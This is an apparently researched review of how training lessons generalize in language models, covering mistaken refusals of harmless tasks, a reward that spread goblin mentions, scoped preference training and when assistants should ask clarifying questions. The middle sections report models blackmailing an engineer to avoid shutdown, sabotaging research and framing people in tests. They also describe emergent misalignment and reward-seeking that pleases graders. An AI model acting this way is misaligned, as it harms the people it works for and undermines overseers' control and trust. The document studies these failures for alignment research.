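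| Share of requests refused | Before | One direction removed everywhere | Adjustment for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with alarming content | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Removing the single direction cut correct refusals by 45 percentage points and mistaken refusals by only 30. An adjustment tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals, but it still more than halved the correct ones, which few developers would accept. The evidence that mistaken refusals vary by task is also limited, because all 48 in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

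In the older Llama model they studied, Chen and colleagues found that harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them were easy to tell apart in the middle layers but overlapped more and more in later ones. Maskey and colleagues instead found that requests refused by mistake were grouped with other requests for the same task. The first study looked at requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a program, while the second looked at requests that contain harmful text, such as a threat to be translated. Both suggest that a model can refuse a request even when it has information that would justify answering. Assistants with memory had a similar problem when they correctly labelled a preference as unsuitable and then used it in the reply.

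### How a reward for one personality filled ChatGPT with goblins

An approval can be applied too widely in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a reward meant for one optional personality.

The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, so staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked them to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Nobody found this very alarming, since a goblin in one answer can be charming and no standard test measures how often the word appears.

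With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and a dislike of pretension. It accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

The instructions alone did not explain why goblins became more common with each new model, so OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The developers had meant to reward playfulness, but creature metaphors happened to score well as playful.

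*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much training multiplies that kind of answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers mention a goblin, and training multiplies those by 1.5 because they tend to be more playful. Their share rises to 15 in 105, or 14.3 percent, and then to 20 percent after a second round. If no answer had mentioned a goblin at first, the covariance would have been zero and the habit could not have grown.

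This explains the goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality but not those elsewhere, since OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet staff found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

If the model had learned to mention goblins only under the Nerdy personality, mentions elsewhere would have stayed flat. If training had instead raised the score of "goblin" by a fixed amount everywhere, the chance of this rare word would have grown by about the same factor in every setting. For example, a rise from 1 to 5 percent under the Nerdy personality would go with a rise from 0.02 to 0.1 percent elsewhere. The real pattern was close to the second case. It resembles the reward model with two weights, where comparisons from one context also moved the weight for all the others.

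OpenAI then made the problem worse by reusing the model's answers. Developers often use good answers from one stage of training as examples for a later stage or model. Some of the answers OpenAI reused mentioned goblins, so the next model learned from them without any Nerdy instructions attached. In the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

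OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress the goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

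Filtering the training data can also remove too much or too little. A filter that removes every goblin also removes the ones in fantasy stories, and one that keeps the stories may leave some of the habit in place. Filtering also often fails to remove the unwanted trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models had picked up from training on another model's answers, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the confusion, but dropping the same prompts from training did not. Other answers from the original model evidently still carried the trait, and Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

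### A lesson that stayed near its examples

Anthropic had the opposite problem with its Claude 4 models. In a set of fictional tests, a model worked on its own with access to a company's email, which might show that an engineer was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this out.

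They think the main cause was that earlier safety training had not covered this kind of situation. Nearly all of it consisted of chats with a user, in which the models had no tools. Claude had learned how to behave in a chat, but when it read a dramatic story about an AI with a goal and an enemy, it seems to have continued the story the way science fiction usually does. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so the good behaviour was apparently tied in part to the name.

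The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas, kept about 10,000 cases in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to the tests.

They then changed how the model explained itself in the examples. While generating the examples, they added instructions to think carefully about ethics, honesty or human oversight, then deleted those instructions before training. The actions were still the right ones, but the responses now discussed the ethical problem instead of passing over it.

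| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. The examples were much less like the tests, but training on them worked just as well on the tests as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on the test-like dilemmas had improved test results without reducing misconduct in such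 audits.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. A developer who measured only blackmail would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone, and one of their checks supports this. Before training on the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When they skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. So the unfamiliar setting alone didn't make the advice effective, and the content of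 the answers mattered a great deal. But the rewriting could also have changed other things, such as the advice itself or its tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the reasons contributed.

Training one experimental model on a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

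### Lessons that carried, and lessons that faded

Other attempts have had less success. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs and found that it behaved worse in situations similar to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic chats and tasks, training on documents about good AIs gave about the same results as training on documents about bad ones. OpenAI used a different model and different documents from Anthropic, and either difference could explain its worse results. A good result with Claude may therefore not hold for other models.

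The results in *Teaching Claude Why* may not hold across all of Claude's behaviour. Seven months later, in December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of the company's training in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by someone close to the work, not a new experiment. It is compatible with the earlier results, since a method can work well on blackmail and still leave other traits confined to the situations that the examples covered.

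However, training against a measured fault sometimes improves behavior beyond the tests used to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten faults, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several public tests at once without making the model less capable. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Using several tests of the same fault may have ruled out tricks that worked on only one of them.

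OpenAI has also reported broad gains from rewarding good traits, such as truthfulness and accepting correction, in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used their own data to reproduce the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models. The gains extended to subjects not covered in training and to other tests of good behaviour. The results were much weaker on two other models, so similar training can generalize much further in one model than in another. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those two models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

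### What decides how far a lesson reaches

Training on a thousand refusals led to refusals of harmless questions, while training on 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas barely changed behaviour even in nearly identical tests. Part of the reason may be that a refusal is nearly the same text whatever the request, so the effects of different examples add up in training, and a model can produce a refusal anywhere. Good conduct in a dilemma, such as leaving a rival's files alone, looks different in every story. A model can learn to imitate such examples without learning anything it could use in a new story, unless the examples also include a reason that applies there too.

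What a model learned beforehand also affects how far the training reaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. In the Bayesian account of scope, two learners who see the same objections can likewise reach different conclusions if they start with different priors.

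The variety of the training also affects how far it reaches. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from four organizations, proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

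As a simplified example, suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps evenly among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while a strategy that works in all of them gets 1,000. With 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10 steps, but the general strategy still gets 1,000.

Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary training chats containing harmful requests. The user's messages stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved modestly faster on tests of blackmail and sabotage. The added material may have made the model less likely to limit safe behaviour to plain chats.

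But a strategy that works everywhere isn't necessarily one the developers want. Working out what the grader rewards and doing that would succeed in almost any environment, and the framework predicts that varied training favours this kind of reward-seeking too. Variety can therefore make a model honest in more situations if honest answers earn the most in every environment, but if some environments reward a convincing lie, it makes the model try to please the grader in more situations.

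Narrow training doesn't always produce a narrow trait, either. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Hitchhiking is one possible mechanism. If a general willingness to harm the user makes insecure code more likely, then rewarding the code also rewards the willingness, just as rewarding playfulness rewarded goblins. A developer who trained a model on a single programming task could therefore still need to check how it gives medical advice.

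## When should a system ask what the objection covers?

After a user objects to something, a system can apply the objection to a new case, not apply it, or ask. Suppose the user has deleted an emoji from an email to the boss, and the assistant is now drafting an email to a colleague that would normally include one. Leaving in an emoji the user doesn't want does 5 units of harm, since the email goes out under the user's name. Removing one the user would have liked does 2 units, and interrupting the user with a question does 1.

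The best choice depends on the chance that the objection covers the colleague. In the Bayesian calculation for the boss email, that chance was either 37 or 80 percent, depending on how the assistant assumed the objection arose.

| Chance that the objection covers the colleague | Leave the emoji | Remove it | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | about 1.8 | about 1.3 | 1 | Ask |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | Remove it |

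If there is an 80 percent chance that the objection covers the emoji, for example, leaving it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With these numbers, asking has the lowest expected loss when the chance is between 20 and 50 percent. The assistant should leave the emoji below that range and remove it above.

If the user is busy and asking a question means a loss of 1.5, the assistant should remove the emoji without asking at a 37 percent chance that the objection covers this email, even though the user probably wants the emoji. For this one email, a question with a loss above about 1.43 is never worth asking, whatever the chance. But the answer could also decide later emails. Without an answer, the expected loss over two emails to colleagues would be about 2.5, so one question with a loss of 1.5 would be worth asking. The benefit is smaller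 if the user would have noticed the missing emoji in the first email and put it back, since that would have answered the question anyway.

### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a general rule for language models. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action given the system's current beliefs, b. If the user gives answer y, the beliefs change to b_y. The value of question q is then

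VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The system asks the question with the highest value, provided that this exceeds the cost of asking. In the 37 percent case, V(b) is about −1.3, the expected cost of removing the emoji. A reliable answer about colleagues would raise it to 0, so the question is worth about 1.3.

To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues prompted a language model to estimate how likely each possible intention was, predict the user's answers to several closed questions, and revise its estimates after each predicted answer. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with different penalties for asking a question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold,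 which ignores how bad a mistake would be. Someone may be happy for an assistant to guess about an emoji at 63 percent confidence, but not about deleting a folder. The researchers set the penalties themselves, however, so the tests don't show how much questions annoy real people.

Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants whose stored preferences may be outdated or planted by an attacker, proves a rule for when to ask if all mistakes are equally bad. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the system's best guess is wrong exceeds the burden of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The proof assumes that wrong answers are equally likely in both directions.

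A small error rate also matters in the emoji example, where the losses are unequal. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected loss from asking at 37 percent is 1 for the question plus about 0.3 for the resulting mistakes, which is slightly more than the expected loss from removing the emoji without asking.

### Which question to ask

The assistant could ask about another case, the scope itself, or the reason for the objection. The earlier calculation with strong sampling gave a 63 percent chance that the objection covers only emails to the boss, 32 percent that it covers all work messages, and 5 percent that it covers everything. The table compares three questions by the information they provide, measured in bits, where a question with two equally likely answers provides 1 bit.

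| Question | Chance of each answer | Information | Value for the email to the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I leave emojis out for colleagues too? | Yes 37%, no 63% | 0.95 bits | 1.3 |
| Would you want one in a birthday greeting to a friend? | Yes 95%, no 5% | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Is this about your boss, all work messages or everything? | 63%, 32%, 5% | 1.15 bits | 1.3 |

The birthday question doesn't help with this email, because the assistant should remove the emoji whatever the answer. If the user doesn't want emojis even for friends, the objection certainly covers colleagues. If the user does want them for friends, the chance that the objection covers colleagues falls only to 33 percent, and removing the emoji still carries less expected harm than keeping it.

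A question can therefore be informative but useless for the task at hand. In the 80 percent case, the birthday question would split the candidate scopes more evenly than the question about colleagues (0.88 bits against 0.72), but its answer couldn't change what the assistant should do with this email.

Asking about the scope directly narrows the candidates most, because each answer leaves only one. But it takes the user more thought and offers only scopes the assistant has already considered. If the user objected because the emoji displayed badly on the boss's phone, none of the three answers is right. Asking for the reason could reveal that, much as questions about attributes help a recommender identify what put someone off a film. But if the user says the email was formal, the assistant still has to judge whether the one to the colleague is formal too.

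### Asking which features matter

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested whether naming the important features helps a reward model learn. In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They also compare the mushrooms' features and say which ones mattered to the choice.

The method then assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant, and uses that assumption to create extra comparisons. Suppose a user prefers a short draft without an emoji to a long draft with one, and says the emoji was the reason. The system swaps the lengths and records that the user would also prefer a long draft without an emoji to a short draft with one. The reward model can then no longer use length to predict the choice.

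With simulated users, this method needed fewer comparisons than one that learned only from choices, especially when few features mattered. It also did better with descriptions of flight preferences that real people wrote.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each way of giving feedback. Those who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated and took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. The group that chose and also described the important features in words did not differ significantly from the group that only chose, but with 12 people per group, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The researchers had told everyone which mushrooms to prefer and why, so the study shows that people can report reasons they were given, but it doesn't show that they know the reasons for their own preferences.

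A user's silence about a feature can also apply narrowly or broadly. Someone who mentions only the emoji may not have cared about length in this email but may care a great deal in the next. Peng and colleagues took the more cautious reading, treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the values in that comparison. Their reward model is a weighted sum, like the robots' cost functions, so it can't learn that a preference depends on a condition unless it has a feature for that condition.

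### Letting a language model ask

A person who likes articles about tennis may want news of professional tournaments or advice on their own serve. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks the user questions about such differences.

The researchers recruited 388 people and studied three subjects: which articles a person would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and what a valid email address looks like. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes, using concrete cases to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions, depending on the group. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, judged existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases,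 and the researchers measured how much probability it gave to the person's real answers.

The interviews led to better final predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. The gains were modest, but the interviews used a 2023 model that received only a short instruction on what to ask, so a current model might do better.

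The interviews didn't noticeably change what people wanted. On the test cases, people who had talked to GPT-4 gave about the same answers as people who had written descriptions. This matters for questions about scope because asking "Should I leave emojis out everywhere?" might suggest a broader rule than the user had in mind.

### How often models ask, and what they find out

In the GATE study, the researchers told the model to ask questions. Without that instruction, language models have often just answered. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when they were given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones.

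The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best. Two findings still bear on objections. When explaining why a question was ambiguous, the models mentioned scope much less often than people did. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. Models also asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages. A prompt full of remembered preferences might have a similar effect, but Su and Cardie didn't test that.

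*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes two other benchmarks with similar results. On one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. On the other, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that label is doubtful because every task lacked some information, even if the models could complete some tasks without it.

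When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked questions, their first came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the task, respectively. To measure the effect of such delays, the researchers gave agents the missing information at set points. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40 percent without the information. It rose to 78 percent when the information arrived 10 percent of the way through, but only to 50 percent when it arrived 30 percent of the way through. By 70 percent of the way through, the information no longer helped.

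A preference about emojis is closer to a missing rule than to a missing goal. On a set of coding tasks with missing rules, the success rate was 56 percent if the rule never arrived, 81 percent if it arrived early, and still 68 percent if it arrived near the end. An assistant can remove emojis from a finished report more easily than it can redo a report written for the wrong goal. But if it sends emails as it writes them, it has to ask before sending the first one.

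*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about the right things. Its benchmark has 43 planning tasks in which another person or a simulated user knows facts missing from the records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound equally important but don't. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best routes change if vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

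Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 percent of the tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start. So the models could mostly plan well enough but were poor at working out what they needed to know. The test didn't allow general questions such as "any other constraints?", which might have helped them in real use.

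### Tired users and unreliable answers

The most obvious objection to asking is that people tire of it. The calculation can allow for this by giving each further question a larger penalty. If the penalty is 1 for the first question and 1.5 for the next, the assistant should ask about one email to a colleague but not interrupt again over a similar one. It could also ask about the scope once, instead of asking about each new recipient. But the calculation depends on a good estimate of the user's patience. The mushroom study offers some evidence that detailed questions are tiresome, since even participants who were paid to answer them became frustrated.

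People may also not know their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. Someone who deletes an emoji in a hurry may likewise say "it was too informal" because that sounds sensible. A system that accepts this explanation could apply it to jokes and exclamation marks the user would have been happy to keep.

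Even people who know what they want may not say it. In the planning study, when the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of an ordinary simulated user's replies. This suggests that tests with simulated users can make asking look more effective than it is.

A user may also state a rule that is broader than they would endorse case by case. One participant in the GATE study wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written rules than with no information, though the difference may have been due to chance.

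An assistant can check a stated rule against concrete cases before storing it. If the user says "no emojis at work", the assistant could ask whether that includes a chat with a teammate about lunch. Borderline cases like this are the most useful because a user who means "in formal emails" would answer differently from one who means all work messages. Asking about a formal email to the boss would not help, since both users would object to emojis there.

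The GATE results give this some support. For email addresses, questions about concrete cases were the only kind that led to significantly better predictions than no information. But those participants judged cases without first stating a rule, so the study didn't test confirmation. Judging cases also avoids part of the problem with reasons, since a user can know an emoji looks wrong in a message without being able to explain why.

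### Acting cautiously instead of asking

When nobody is available to answer, a system can act cautiously instead. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an early method for this, called inverse reward design. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, not as a complete statement of what they want in every situation. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. If the robot later encounters lava, the reward function is not a reliable guide. Lava would be disastrous under some of the preferences that fit the designer's choice of reward function, so a robot that plans for bad possibilities goes around it.

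This works well when there is a harmless alternative, such as a slightly longer route. The assistant has no such alternative, because leaving out an emoji can also be a mistake. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the user who wants a birthday greeting dislikes emojis everywhere. The expected loss is about 0.2 if the assistant leaves the emoji in and about 1.9 if it removes it, so it should leave it in. An assistant that considers only the worst case compares a loss of 5 for leaving it in with a loss of 2 for removing it, and removes it. The same reasoning would remove emojis from every other message, so one deletion would lead to a general ban that the assistant thought the user was unlikely to want.

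Weighing the probabilities makes this less severe but doesn't prevent it. An assistant that can't ask should remove the emoji whenever the chance that the objection applies is above 29 percent. For every 100 users in the 37 percent case, it would remove an emoji that 63 of them wanted, and many wouldn't notice. The assistant could reduce this problem by adding a note beside the draft, such as "I left out the emoji." Reading the note takes less effort than answering a question, and it lets users see the error.

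### Company guidelines on interpreting requests

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its models, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so offering just one would be too literal. Someone who wants a smoother essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Similarly, an assistant that removed only the one emoji might be reading the deletion too literally, while one that also dropped the user's jokes might be reading it too liberally.

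Under its constitution, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Being unhelpful is not automatically safe, which is a reason not to treat every uncertain case as forbidden. In the constitution, Anthropic favours judgement over strict rules and explains the rules it does include, in line with its findings about training on reasons.

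OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It advises the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate.

These passages discuss requests rather than objections, and they state what the companies want without showing how their models behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before this version of the constitution, so its record of asking in 23 percent of sessions doesn't show whether the guidance works. The advice to ask about genuine ambiguity also doesn't specify how much uncertainty justifies an interruption.

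## Can examples or written rules mark the limits of a preference?

Even after a user explains what an objection covers, the assistant has to apply it to cases the user never mentioned. A model that has just learned "No emojis in emails to my boss" may also drop emojis from a chat with a teammate, even though the rule specifies the type of message and the recipient. Developers have mainly tried to prevent this either by training the model on both cases where the preference applies and cases where it doesn't, or by storing the preference outside the model and adding a separate step that decides when to use it.

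### Training on both sides of the boundary

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues built a training method based on dividing cases into in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope. The method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), starts from a single sentence of feedback. In one of their examples, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet.

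GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various languages. For each category, it writes requests that the feedback covers, such as one for a basic queue class in Python. It also writes near-scope requests, which should get the same answer as before the feedback. Examples are a request for good C++ libraries for trees and a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The question mentions Python, but a code snippet would not answer it. Out-of-scope requests, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing collection.

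The model then answers every request as it normally would. For the in-scope requests, it also rewrites its answer to follow the feedback. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

The first part teaches the model to prefer each rewritten answer, y⁺, to its original answer, y⁻. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

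−log σ(log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]),

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and π is the probability that the model gives it during training. The other two parts are −log π(y), where y is the original answer, so they grow if the model becomes less likely to answer as it did before. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much they count.

Suppose training doubles the probability of an email to the boss without an emoji and halves the probability of the one with an emoji. The loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22. If the same change halves the probability of the original reply in the teammate chat, the near-scope loss rises by 0.69. With λ₂ set to 1, that rise exceeds the 0.47 fall, so training favours changes that affect the email but not the chat.

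### The test on 100 pieces of feedback

Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. For most of the feedback, GPT-4 also scored how well each new answer followed the feedback compared with the original model's answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adherence is the average score on in-scope requests. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope requests.

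| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Imitating the rewritten answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Imitation plus negative examples | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

Compared with prompting, C3PO had somewhat lower adherence but cut unwanted change by more than two thirds, to 0.15. Some of that 0.15 may be noise, because two answers to the same question can differ slightly by chance, and these differences can't cancel out when the score ignores their sign.

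When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, unwanted change roughly halved, but adherence fell nearly as much, so the gap between them hardly changed. The model seems to have become less likely to use the feedback anywhere, without getting better at recognizing where it applied. Assistants with memory can show the opposite bias, applying preferences too readily even when they can tell which ones fit.

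The negative examples were the same near-scope and out-of-scope requests that C3PO used, each with the original model's answer. Adding them to imitation training also lowered both numbers, probably because imitation shows the model a whole rewritten answer without showing what changed, so the examples of keeping the old behaviour weaken the new behaviour everywhere. DPO compares the rewritten answer with the original answer to the same request, which makes the change much clearer. But DPO without the negative examples did worst, so C3PO's result depended on both DPO and the negative examples.

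Research on wrong answers supports the same conclusion. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect ones, then chose the answer that the first copy favoured most relative to the second. Accuracy was 66 percent with the correct-answer copy alone and 81 percent with both. Plausible wrong answers helped most, such as "salt water" when the question asked which substance is a compound. Training on correct answers alone barely made such near misses less likely. The result supports using close contrasts in general more than it supports C3PO's particular design, because the study used wrong answers to questions rather than requests outside a preference's scope. The harmless requests that reduced over-refusal also worked best when they closely resembled the harmful ones.

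Stephan and colleagues found that a stricter constraint can reduce adherence to a preference. Adherence fell substantially when they made the model match the original model's full set of word probabilities on requests outside the scope, instead of only keeping the original answers likely. They also trained preferences separately, each in its own small set of extra weights, and combined them in pairs by adding the weights together. Across ten pairs, this caused almost no loss of adherence and no extra unwanted change.

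### What has followed C3PO

C3PO generated all its examples before training. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes newer methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards during training, so the model learns from its own improved answers.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) builds contrasting pairs from a model's answers that meet at least half, but not all, of a request's requirements. Suppose someone asks for a short email without emojis and the model writes a short email with one. A corrected draft is better under the original request. A second model then writes a request that the flawed draft does satisfy, such as one for a short, cheerful email with an emoji, and the flawed draft is better under that request. The first model therefore can't learn from these pairs that emojis are always bad.

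Real feedback often mixes several messages with different scopes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a system that splits a user's reply into parts and labels each part "Fix", "Spec" or "Null". A "Fix" is something that every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy. A "Null" offers no reliable lesson for the original request, such as a new request for a poem. In the paper's data from real conversations, 43 to 44 percent of the parts were optional refinements and only 18 to 19 percent were fixes, so a system that turned all feedback into default behaviour would often overgeneralize.

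SLIFT trains the fixes into the model's default behaviour. A second component, trained on the refinements, reads each request and draft and either keeps the draft or suggests a change. It needs examples of drafts that should be kept to learn when not to suggest a change. With Ministral3-14B, a small open model, SLIFT met all the instructions in 69.7 percent of requests on a standard test. Without the "keep" examples, the figure fell to 57.6 percent, below the model's 65.9 percent before any training.

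That drop suggests that the second component was making changes where it shouldn't, although the test measured instruction-following, not overgeneralization. SLIFT also learns from many people's conversations at once. One user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The draft already did everything the user had asked, but the second component shortened the opening and turned two questions into bullet points to suit a busy manager. An automatic judge preferred the result, but SLIFT had learned this refinement from other people's feedback, and the user had never expressed that preference.

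### Who wrote the examples?

The main criticism of C3PO is that GPT-4 has to infer the scope of a preference before it can write the examples, and C3PO then trains the model on any mistake. Suppose a user asks for no emojis in "emails to my boss" but means every message to the boss. If GPT-4 lists a text message to the boss as a near-scope case, C3PO will train the model to keep using emojis there.

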